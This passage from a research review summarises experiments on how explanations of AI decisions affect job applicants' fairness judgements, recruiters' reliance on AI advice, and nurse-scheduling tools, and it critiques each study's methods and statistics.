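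All participants knew that a virtual character would conduct the interview. Some also read what the program analyses, such as eye movement, gestures, pitch and pauses in speech. Others read the reasons for the analysis, for instance that the program can infer personality traits that help assess a candidate's fit. A final group read both. Participants rated fairness and the employer's attractiveness on scales from 1 to 5, and creepiness and privacy concerns on scales from 1 to 7.

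| What the students read | Fairness | Emotional creepiness | Privacy concerns | Employer's attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.72 | 3.37 | 4.38 | 2.95 |
| What the program analyses | 2.31 | 4.08 | 5.07 | 2.63 |
| Why it is useful | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.49 | 3.06 |
| Both | 2.81 | 3.83 | 4.85 | 2.99 |

The description of what the program analyses made the interview seem creepier, by 0.7 to 0.8 points, and increased concerns about privacy. The justification raised perceived fairness. Students who read only the justification rated fairness about half a standard deviation higher than those who read the description, whether or not they also read the justification.

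However, students who were given information did not find the employer more attractive than students who were told almost nothing. The students noticed when they had received more information, but the groups hardly differed in how transparent they rated the procedure, and the group that read the most gave the lowest rating. With 31 students in each group, small differences in the table mean little.

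The experiment explains a puzzling result from the team's earlier work. In 2018 they gave participants either almost no information about an automated interview or a detailed description. The description improved some reactions and worsened others, and its positive and negative effects on the employer's attractiveness offset each other. It covered both what the program measures and why this is useful, so the team could not tell which part caused the negative effects. The later results suggest it was the list of measurements. Langer and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Newman and others, who unexpectedly found that telling people which features an automated interview analyses can make it seem less fair.

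The justification was the most reassuring message but the least informative, since it would read the same whether or not the interview predicts job performance. However, the list of measurements in this experiment was rather alarming, and a program that scores certificates and years of experience might lose much less acceptance by disclosing its criteria.

### A reason for the rejection

The best evidence for explanations comes from experiments that gave people a reason for the result. *Rejected by an AI?* reports one such experiment with 921 working-age Austrians. They imagined that they had applied for a post as senior marketing manager, sat through an unpleasant interview with overly personal questions, and been rejected by email. Either a human recruiter or an AI-based conversational agent had conducted the interview and selected the candidates. Half of the emails gave no reason. The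 others stated that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

When an AI made the decision, giving the reason raised every rating on the five-point scales: the perceived fairness of the result by 0.34 points, the perceived fairness of the process by 0.40, the sense of respectful treatment by 0.55, and the intention to recommend the company by 0.38. When a human made the decision, giving the reason also improved the ratings of the process and the treatment, but it did not significantly change the perceived fairness of the result (0.05 points).

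Contrary to the researchers' expectation, giving a reason improved ratings of the result's fairness and of respectful treatment significantly more for the AI than for the human. The other two ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Without a reason, the average intention to recommend the company was 1.49 for the AI and 1.75 for the human. With a reason, the averages were 1.86 and 1.94, so the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

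The letter explained that other candidates had more experience, not how the AI worked, so the experiment does not show that people accept an AI once they understand it. A human recruiter could have sent the same sentence. The letter may have removed the suspicion that the AI had no sensible reason. No group received an empty reason, so the experiment does not separate the effect of this reason from the effect of getting any reason. All average ratings stayed well below 3, the middle of the scale, even in the groups with the best letter.

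Piercy and Baumler's experiment supports the main finding. According to the University of Kansas, applicants responded well to being given a reason, such as that they lacked a particular qualification others had. The form of the reason may also matter. In *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, people judged a personnel decision about a candidate, made by either a human or an AI. Knowing that an AI had made the decision lowered their ratings of its fairness and of their own understanding. Three kinds of explanation narrowed or even closed this gap: similar earlier cases, a statement that the system was certified, and an account of how changes in the inputs would affect the result. But the paper also cites two earlier studies, by Binns and others and by Dodge and others, in which people rated explanations based on similar cases as less fair than other kinds, so there is no settled ranking of formats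 that an employer could rely on.

Explanations do not always have much effect, even in online experiments. *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* describes a mock program called JobMatcher that matches people with jobs. The researchers built breaches of trust into a match and gave different groups different explanations of them. The explanations had limited effect on people's trust in the program and on their understanding of the match. This need not count against explanations, because a good account of what went wrong in a bad match should not necessarily restore trust in the program.

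### Claims that the system is fair

Assuring applicants that hiring software is unbiased, without giving details, can make it seem less fair. Piercy and Baumler told some participants that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known not to be biased. The claim improved perceptions of the hiring manager, with or without an algorithm to help. When the algorithm decided alone, perceived fairness was lower among participants who heard the claim than among those who did not. According to the university's account, Piercy advises employers to say as little as possible about their use of AI, "whether or not that is the just thing to do".

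*Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,382 people in total. When participants learned that an algorithm led to more women or members of racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did, they credited it with more ability, benevolence and integrity, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. When they learned that it led to fewer being hired, these effects were reversed.

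People in these experiments evidently took in the content, since a message that reassured only by its form would have raised trust in both cases. An auditor could also check the comparison, unlike the statement that an algorithm is "known" to be unbiased. Still, a higher number of women hired does not prove fairness, because it depends on who applied and how well they were qualified. Willingness to adopt an algorithm is also the reaction of a potential user, and an applicant whose chances fall because of the algorithm may feel differently.

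People also like algorithms that ignore gender. In the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, a third group of workers knew that the algorithm did not use gender. In this group, 59.1% chose the algorithm, 12 percentage points more than in the baseline. Disclosing the formula had a much smaller effect. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) likewise found that people consider hiring algorithms procedurally fairest when they disregard protected traits. People also viewed companies that used such algorithms more favourably and were more motivated to apply to them.

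This preference is a poor guide to which algorithm is fair. Women did better in the job task than men with the same test scores, so an algorithm that ignored gender would underrate them. The formula's deduction for men reflected this difference, but it favored women too strongly in the close pairings that the researchers constructed. There, the algorithm hired the woman 85% of the time, although she was the stronger candidate in only 63% of pairs. The workers had not seen the formula when they chose, so they seem to have objected to the use of gender on principle. An employer can therefore gain more acceptance by changing a criterion people dislike than by explaining it.

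### Employees: leave, tasks and performance ratings

Unlike applicants, employees have to keep working with the system and with the colleagues it favours. In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a human or an automated system had turned down their request for leave. Some received no explanation. Others received one based on the norm of equality (everyone gets the same) or equity (people get what they have earned). An equity-based explanation could be that colleagues who worked last Christmas have priority this year.

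The participants felt that the human treated them better and gave them more of a say, but that the automated system was more consistent. The lack of an explanation made them feel less well informed only when a human had decided. They may expect reasons from a manager but not from a scheduling program. In the Austrian experiment, by contrast, giving a reason improved perceived fairness more when the AI decided than when the human did. The two studies measured different aspects of fairness in different situations, and the evidence does not yet show that explanations generally help one kind of decision more than the other.

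Pomrehn and Wehner examined whether transparency about an algorithm can make employees' reactions worse. They assigned each of 354 German employees to one of twelve scenarios, in which a human or an algorithm allocated work, allocated training or evaluated performance. Half of the scenarios gave little information about how the decision was made, while the other half listed the parameters, such as speech rate, voice intensity and eye or body movements. Employees then rated their privacy concerns, how creepy the situation felt, and their opportunity to perform, meaning whether they could show their abilities.

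With the algorithm, the additional detail made almost no difference, lowering ratings of the opportunity to perform by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. With a human manager, it lowered them by 0.47 points, perhaps because people find it stranger for a manager to track their eye movements than for a program to do so. The detail had no significant effect on creepiness or privacy concerns in either case. The experiment therefore did not show that transparency about algorithms either backfires or helps.

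The use of an algorithm mattered far more than the amount of detail. In the versions with little detail, employees rated their opportunity to perform 1.24 points lower when an algorithm rather than a human allocated work. The difference was 0.79 points for performance evaluation and only 0.30 for training. This contradicts the idea that people mind algorithms least in supposedly mechanical tasks such as allocating work. Pomrehn and Wehner suggest that German employees may associate the allocation of work with a good relationship to their supervisor. If so, clearly explaining the rules of shift-planning software may not be enough for employees to accept it.

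Each of the twelve scenarios had only about 30 employees, so the exact differences between the tasks are uncertain. The amount of detail is also only one aspect of an explanation. An employee who knows that a program records her speech rate may still not know why she got a poor rating or how to get a better one.

### After good news and bad news

The experiments give little support to the theoretical prediction that explanations matter most to people who did not get what they wanted. Among the applicants to the survey pool, the explanation made accepted and rejected people feel better informed to about the same degree, and it did not clearly make either group see the procedure as fairer. A 2022 study by Shulner-Tal and others, which *Who Made That Decision and Why?* summarises, found the reverse of the prediction: explanations barely affected perceived fairness after a negative result but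 played a significant role after a positive one. They improved understanding in both cases.

The result has a much larger effect than any explanation. Accepted applicants in the survey-pool experiment rated the fairness of the result about three points higher on a seven-point scale than rejected applicants did, although the researchers had accepted or rejected them at random. An employer that surveys only the people it hired will therefore get favorable answers about almost any tool.

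Using an algorithm instead of a human may worsen reactions to favourable decisions more than reactions to unfavourable ones. In eleven studies of how consumers react to company decisions, such as accepting or rejecting their applications, *Thumbs Up or Down* found that people reacted less positively to a favourable decision when an algorithm rather than a human had made it. The difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. The proposed explanation is that people find it easier to take credit for a success when a human has judged them. *Fairness perceptions of algorithm-driven hiring procedures* found that, among applicants, algorithms were at a disadvantage after both favourable and unfavourable decisions. The applicants an employer wants to hire may therefore mind the use of AI too, although employers tend to worry about the reaction of those they reject.

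### What participants in a scenario cannot do

Participants who play Ms Huber cannot object that she does have 15 years of experience, because the researchers wrote the reason and nothing in her imaginary file contradicts it. A real applicant can compare the reason with her own record and may find a mistake. Scenarios with invented reasons therefore mostly show how people react to explanations they have no grounds to doubt.

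Participants also cannot appeal the decision, complain to a regulator or apply again next year. These reactions matter most to employers, and also to legislators who want people to be able to contest decisions. The workers who chose between a manager and an algorithm at least acted on their preference, but they did so for 50 pence and before they knew whether they had been successful.

The experiments also mostly measure immediate reactions, because participants usually read one message and answer questions within minutes. A reason that seems considerate in an applicant's first rejection letter may seem formulaic in the twentieth, particularly if applicants compare letters and find the same sentence. Members of a team can see over time whether the shift planner follows the rule it supposedly applies. Such experience could strengthen or destroy the effect of an explanation, but a single questionnaire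 would not capture that change.

Scenarios may sometimes understate the benefits of explanations. A real rejection hurts more than an imaginary one, and a truthful reason might be more useful to someone who has to decide whether to take a course or look for another occupation. Large employers, which send thousands of rejection letters anyway, could test this by randomly assigning rejected applicants to letters with or without an accurate individual reason, then counting appeals, corrected errors and new applications. Where the law already entitles applicants to a reason, an employer could not withhold it for an experiment, but could vary how it words the reason and whether it offers one before applicants ask.

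## Experiments with recruiters and managers who use the tools

Unlike applicants, recruiters and managers make the decisions, so experiments with them can test whether explanations raise trust, change decisions, or improve them. In several of the hiring experiments below, explanations made people feel better informed or follow the tool more closely, but no experiment found that explanations helped people notice the tool's mistakes.

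Real hiring has no established right answers, so the researchers set their own, using a formula, a strict list of criteria or the average judgement of a few trained raters. Their experiments show how well people use advice when a right answer exists, but recruiters often have to work out first what makes a good candidate.

### Better ratings without better understanding

Kalff and Simbeck ran an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany. They rebuilt the ranking screen of a commercial recruiting tool and first showed it to everyone without an explanation. Each manager then saw the screen with one of three explanations, chosen at random. "Important features" named the factors behind the results but not their weights, "What if?" gave counterfactuals, and "Ranking criteria" described the criteria the model uses in general.

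The managers rated each screen for trustworthiness, transparency, clarity, usefulness and how well they could act on it. All three explanations raised the average rating a little: from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 for ranking criteria.

Kalff and Simbeck tested the managers' understanding by asking them to judge five statements about each screen, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The possible answers were yes, no and "you can't tell". The table shows the average number of correct answers, first without and then with the explanation. It groups the managers by AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills needed to understand and assess AI systems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

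| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

A list of ranking criteria is the easiest explanation to produce, but it reduced understanding in every group. Counterfactuals confused the managers with low AI literacy and made no clear difference to the others. Guessing every answer would give 1.67 correct answers on average, and most groups did only moderately better than that, with or without an explanation.

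Kalff and Simbeck advise caution about the one large improvement. The highly literate managers who later saw the important features had done worse on the plain screen than any other group. Random assignment should have made them similar to the other two groups of highly literate managers, who scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same screen. A group that scores unusually low by chance tends to do better the next time, even without help. Measured from those scores, the improvement would be about 0.9 to 1.1 points instead of 1.4. That is still a large improvement, but it is based on roughly 45 people.

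Another weakness is that everyone saw the plain version first and nobody saw it twice, so practice, boredom or the sight of a fuller screen may have contributed to the changes. The order cannot explain why important features did better than ranking criteria, though, because both were shown second.

### What AI literacy changes

The rise in ratings was statistically significant only among managers with medium or high AI literacy. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that people need some prior knowledge to benefit from explanations. This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. Ratings rose almost as much among managers with low literacy (0.2 to 0.3 points) as among those with high literacy (about 0.3 to 0.4 points). Only 91 managers had low literacy, and they were divided among three explanations, so an effect of this size could easily have gone undetected.

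The managers also rated their own AI literacy, including how well they could explain how AI applications make decisions. Those who rated themselves highest understood the plain screen worst, with 2.0 to 2.5 correct answers, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 among those who rated themselves lowest. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. If they are right, the questionnaire measured confidence as much as knowledge, and an employer should not choose the people who check an AI's recommendations by asking them how much they know about AI.

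The experiment shows that customers can give a screen better ratings when a vendor surveys them about a new explanation, even if they understand the screen less well. The managers did not have to select anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations would have changed or improved their decisions.

### When the recruiter knows something the AI does not

A recruiter who has met an applicant knows things that are not in the file. This is one of the main reasons for leaving the decision to a person, and Chen and colleagues tested what happens to such knowledge when the AI shows its reasoning. Their 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. The experiment worked as follows:

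1. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions to learn what makes a successful candidate.
2. They judged 20 candidates from two ratings between 1 and 5, for education and experience. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.
3. They studied the ten past decisions once more, now with a third rating for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns from meeting someone in person.
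4. They judged another 20 candidates with all three ratings. The AI still had only education and experience, and participants knew this.

Participants earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, but were not told along the way which ones were correct. A formula determined the right answers, giving education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. The AI was not given the personality fit, which mattered most. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating added 6 points for personality fit, compared with 4.8 for experience and 4 for education. The researchers had set the weights so that the AI would do better than people who had the same information, but worse than people who also knew the personality fit.

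One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another group also saw a brief line of reasoning, and the last group saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation. The reasoning was edited output from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
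| Agreement with the AI, participant also knows personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All groups made much better decisions by using their extra knowledge, but participants who saw the AI's reasoning departed from its recommendation less often and improved less. Chen and colleagues call this the crowding out of unique human knowledge. Participants knew that the AI lacked a fact, because the researchers had told them. They had also committed to a decision before seeing the recommendation, so they were not just adopting the first answer they were given. Shorter reasoning did not solve the problem, since agreement with the AI was almost the same with one line of reasoning as with three.

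The gain in the last row of the table is the difference between a group's accuracy in the two halves of the experiment. It shrinks if the group does worse with the extra fact, but also if the group already did better without it. According to Chen and colleagues, seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when it made sense to follow the AI. Some of the two-to-three-point shortfall in the gain therefore reflects higher accuracy at the start. The agreement rates in the second half are clearer evidence of crowding out, because participants who saw the AI's reasoning followed it about four points more often, even though they now had a fact that the AI lacked.

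Chen and colleagues describe higher agreement as higher trust, but agreement measures reliance. The participants were not professionals. Experienced recruiters might have more confidence in their own impression of a candidate, or they might be more easily persuaded by reasoning in the jargon of their field. Participants also could not tell the AI what they knew and ask it to reconsider, as a recruiter can with a chatbot.

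The result matters for laws that depend on human review, such as California's privacy regulations. A recruiter can review the AI's output together with everything else she knows and still give her own information too little weight. An employer could reduce this risk by having interviewers score candidates separately from the AI and combining the two scores by a fixed rule.

### Wrong advice with a reason attached

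Even without explanations, biased advice can influence the people who are supposed to check it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people pick candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and simulated language models recommended some of them with varying degrees of racial bias. Participants mirrored the models' biases, as the University of Washington reported in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

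An explanation could help here if it showed where the advice went wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues designed their explanations to do this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026). They asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each CV with an algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate, judged by the ratings of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

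Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, English skills and Microsoft Office skills. When a score was inaccurate, its chart showed the same errors. One chart showed a large deduction for an applicant's final grade and a smaller one for her English, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that her score was inaccurate.

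Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low scores. Their ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 27 points when the algorithm was inaccurate and 15 points when it was accurate. But participants who saw the charts corrected the inaccurate scores by roughly three points less than those who did not, judging from the correlation the paper reports. The charts made hardly any difference for accurate scores.

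The charts therefore had the opposite of the intended effect. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to make wrong scores more surprising, and people corrected surprising scores more. The charts did not increase surprise, but they did make participants feel that they understood the algorithm better (an average of 3.04 instead of 2.58 on a five-point scale). Participants' stated trust in the algorithm hardly changed, so a questionnaire on trust would not have revealed the effect on their ratings.

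This finding is somewhat uncertain because the planned analysis did not confirm the hypothesis about explanations, and the difference appeared in a later exploratory analysis. The researchers had, however, mentioned in advance that explanations might persuade people instead of informing them. The algorithm's errors were also large and always in the same direction, whereas a recruiter would more often encounter small errors in both directions. Inexperience does not seem to explain the finding, because the results were similar for the 40% of participants who had selected applicants before.

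Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, found that explanations neither increased nor reduced the influence of wrong advice. They report five experiments, three of which tested explanations, with 791 students in total. Participants looked for a head of quality management for a car company. They compared 16 CVs with a list of criteria and judged each applicant suitable or unsuitable. Eight applicants met all the criteria, and the AI's advice was right for 12 of the 16.

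Two of these experiments used heatmaps, which coloured the words in the CV that most influenced the AI's assessment. In the third, a bar chart showed how far the applicant met each criterion. The researchers chose the bar chart because it makes mistakes easy to see, such as when every bar is green but the AI rates the applicant unsuitable. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Explanation tested | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation | All advised participants, when advice was wrong |
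|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 61.1 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 62.1 |
| Bar chart | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 63.0 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Wrong advice had a much larger effect, lowering the share of correct decisions by 9 to 11 points compared with no advice.

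A participant who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time. No group did that well on average, so human review did not improve on the AI's accuracy. In this experiment, an employer would have gained more from a more accurate AI than from any of the explanations. This is also the main conclusion of Cecil and colleagues.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw a bar chart were about a third of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, than participants who didn't. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some of them were more confident because they had spotted the mistake. But if the charts had exposed many mistakes, participants with a chart would also have made more correct decisions in these cases, and they did not make significantly more.

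The other two experiments did not test explanations, but they suggest that wrong advice can mislead professionals too. Students and HR employees received the same kind of advice, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. The HR employees, who averaged about three years' experience, decided correctly in 71% of cases when the advice was right and in 56% when it was wrong. The students' figures were 73% and 58%.

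The difference in tasks may explain why the charts led people to follow wrong scores in the study by Hunsicker and colleagues but not in the one by Cecil and colleagues. A participant with a strict list of criteria can check whether the applicant has the required degree, whatever the chart shows. When she judges general suitability instead, she has less to check, and a plausible chart may influence her more. Much of real recruiting involves this kind of general judgement.

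### Real explanations against random ones

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, in *Creating Healthy Friction* (2024), compared real explanations with random ones to test whether the content of an explanation matters. Their 30 participants were ten recruiters, ten people who hire for their companies and ten job seekers. Each had to find the best match in a list of five candidates or vacancies, twice with the same list.

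In one round, the explanations showed how much weight the model had given to each link between the candidate and the job, such as earlier work in the same industry. In the other round, the researchers replaced these weights with random numbers. The facts in the random version were mostly the same and true, so it was not an empty reason, but it was wrong about which facts had mattered. Both versions came as a text, a bar chart and a diagram, and the order of the rounds was random.

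| Average for all participants | Random explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time to decide (seconds) | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, only a very large effect would have reached significance. The experiment therefore does not show that real and random explanations work equally well. Because the list stayed the same, most participants also confirmed their first choice in the second round, and only seven changed it. The researchers compared the rounds with a statistical test meant for separate groups, which makes a difference even harder to detect.

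The participants' comments while they worked are more informative than the averages. They often read the explanations to learn more about the candidate rather than to find out why the model had recommended him, and then relied on their own judgement. Many thought similar work experience was the main reason for the model's recommendation. This was correct for the real explanation, but they still thought so when the random explanation gave it a below-average weight. They read their own reasons into the text, and few noticed whether it called a factor "somewhat important" or "very important".

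Participants made slightly worse choices with the real explanations than with the random ones. This may well be chance, but the real explanations could also have steered participants towards the recommendations of a model that was only moderately good at ranking matches. These explanations had a few dominant factors, which the diagram showed as thick lines, and one participant explained a choice by pointing to these lines. The random explanations gave the factors roughly equal weights, which may have left participants to think for themselves.

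Participants wanted explanations that refer directly to the documents, such as a statement that the vacancy requires two years' experience and the candidate has it. A recruiter can check such a statement in seconds. Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that explanations should prompt people to pause and examine a recommendation rather than convince them of it.

### Results from all fields together

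Only a few experiments concern hiring, but there are many on AI advice in other fields. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. The results are in standard deviations, which makes different tasks comparable.

People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). In about 64 of 100 random pairs with one person from each group, the person with explained advice would do better. Most of this benefit comes from the advice, since people with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16) better than people who received the same kind of advice without them. If people from these two groups were paired at random, the person with explanations would do better in 52 or 53 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

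Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag assessed each study's risk of bias from weaknesses in its methods, such as unclear random assignment or results that the researchers may have reported selectively. The advantage of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the studies with a high risk of bias, the overall advantage falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

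No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The advantage was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations based on examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. The results are consistent with cognitive fit theory, since a format that suits one task may hinder another, but they do not confirm it, because most studies did not measure how well the explanation suited the task. Haag could not examine AI literacy either, because most studies had not reported it.

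### Persuasion can look like help

A small average gain in accuracy does not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. An explanation makes people follow right advice more often, by *x* percentage points, and wrong advice more often, by *y* points. If there are only two options, the share of correct decisions changes by

*a* · *x* − (1 − *a*) · *y*

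An explanation without useful content can improve decisions on average if it persuades people to follow the AI's advice more often and the AI is right more than half the time. For example, an explanation might make people follow both right and wrong advice 4 percentage points more often. If the AI is right 75% of the time, as in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, the share of correct decisions then rises by 0.75 · 4 − 0.25 · 4 = 2 percentage points. If the AI is right half the time, the share doesn't change, and if the AI is right less often, the share falls.

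The additional mistakes matter even if an employer is content with the two points, because they are the ones human review is supposed to catch. If the AI is biased, they may also fall on the same kind of applicant each time. To distinguish persuasion from help, researchers have to report decisions made after right and wrong advice separately, as Cecil and colleagues did.

### Trust across 90 studies

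Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies on trust. Their main table gives an average correlation of 0.196 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The text gives 0.194 and calls the relationship moderate in one place and weak in another. It is weak by the scale the paper cites. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust.

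The correlation also does not show that explanations create trust. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and people who already trust a system may also be more likely to call it understandable. This is hard to check because the paper does not distinguish experiments from surveys. The paper also includes 30 studies that measured trust by interviews or observation, but does not make clear how these produced a correlation.

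The results varied widely between studies. The variation that Atf and Lewis report suggests that the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and almost 0.4 in another. A weak average correlation would be a good result if explanations raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, but the pooled figure cannot show whether they did.

### What an average of unlike studies can show

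Such averages combine studies that have little in common. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier pooled analysis, included experiments in which people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, identified dog breeds, judged beer reviews and estimated the fat content of food. Explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations compared with advice alone, almost the same as in Haag's analysis, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30.

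Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which shows where the effect in a new setting is likely to lie. This is more useful to an employer than a confidence interval, which shows how precisely researchers know the average. The prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could considerably harm or improve decisions in an untested task. The results in Haag's larger collection seem more consistent. Without five outliers, most of the variation between studies disappears and the average stays at 0.10.

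Together, the two analyses make it very unlikely that adding an explanation reliably leads to much better decisions. A particular explanation may still work well for a particular task, but the analyses do not show how recruiters would do with it. The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose, and they tend to choose tasks that strangers can complete online in a few minutes. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it would show no benefit from an explanation that let a recruiter decide equally well in half the time.

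The averages may also be out of date for many current tools. Atf and Lewis concentrated on AI that does not generate text, and most of the experiments in the other two analyses used highlighted words, bar charts, examples or rules. A language model writes a fluent argument for each candidate, which is easier to read than a chart and probably more persuasive. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of explanation, and their participants followed it more often even when they had good reason not to.

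## Studies in workplaces, and what they show about teams

Few researchers have tested explanations in workplaces, where people may have to answer to colleagues for following an AI's suggestion. A ward manager who accepts a suggestion from scheduling software, for example, may hear complaints at the next handover. Participants in an online experiment never meet the applicants they reject or the colleagues affected by their choices. Most of the workplace studies below varied something other than the explanation, such as the type of model, the apparent source of a decision, or who could see that a worker had followed the AI.

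### Shift changes with and without a reason

The closest test of explanations in a real personnel task comes from a German hospital. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling program they built and tried out with 16 members of staff. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who regularly draw up rosters, and four were nurses who work rosters made by others.

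The program forecasts how much care the patients will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be absent. It then suggests single changes to an existing roster, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift that already has enough people. A neural network makes the forecasts, but the suggestions come from programmed rules. These rules assign penalty points for overstaffing, understaffing and breaches of working-time limits, and the program searches for changes that lower the total. It can therefore display the actual reason for each suggestion, which is the penalty that the change reduces most.

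One version of the screen showed this reason in a few words under each suggestion, for example "reduction of overstaffing". The other version showed only the suggestions. Every participant worked with both versions, in varying order, and accepted or declined six suggestions in each. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

| Average per participant | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
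| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Trust score | 5.35 | 5.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the suggestions | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the roster | 73.2% | 65.3% |

Only the differences in viewing time were statistically significant. In interviews, however, eleven participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. From the interviews alone, one would have concluded that explanations increase acceptance.

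The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, such as half a suggestion more or less. Acceptance also had little room to rise, since half of the participants accepted at least five of the six suggestions even without reasons. Nobody had determined which suggestions a good planner should accept, so the reasons could have led to better or worse choices even though the totals were similar.

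Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that participants read the reasons instead of checking the roster, and compare this to the effect of placebic explanations. That is possible, but extra text takes time to read, so the share of viewing time spent on text would have risen anyway. Average time on the roster fell from 124 to 104 seconds, which could be due to chance. If the reasons had worked mainly as reassurance, acceptance or trust should also have risen. A third version with empty reasons would have tested the idea directly.

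The participants were more realistic than their task, in which the nurses on the roster were fictitious, the ward was often a different size from the participants' own, and some of the hospital's rules were missing. A manager also knows things about her own staff that she could not know about fictitious nurses, such as who looks after a parent on Tuesdays and who has already worked two weekends in a row. One participant wanted a person to check every roster because "several colleagues have a lot of wishes".

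### Forecasts that show their uncertainty

The same participants also read forecast charts. The simplest showed expected demand or absences as a single line. Another added a shaded band of plausible values, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain, and an on-screen note explained how to read it.

With both charts, participants almost perfectly identified the days when the roster needed changing. They did badly when asked which days had the most or least certain forecast. Many chose the day when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where both missed days and wrongly named days lower the score, they scored about 0.95 for the days that needed action but only 0.28 to 0.50 for the questions about uncertainty.

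The band also lowered the planners' confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence is appropriate when a planner has recognised that a particular forecast is unreliable, but these planners often could not tell which ones were, so their doubts probably did little to improve their decisions.

Even those who understood the band were unsure how to use it. "What do I do with the uncertainty?" one asked. Another suggested scheduling a spare nurse on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend showing such advice on the screen. A line like "plan a reserve for Thursday night" would probably help a busy planner more than a better description of the band.

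### A scheduling system in daily use

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two periods in eight departments of a Taiwanese hospital. In the first half of 2023, managers scheduled 156 nurses by hand. In the second half, a new system did most of the scheduling, and nurses had to work the rosters it produced. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Nurses could look up SHAP explanations of their assignments, and 82 did so regularly. Those who looked more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456, or about 21% of the variance in satisfaction.

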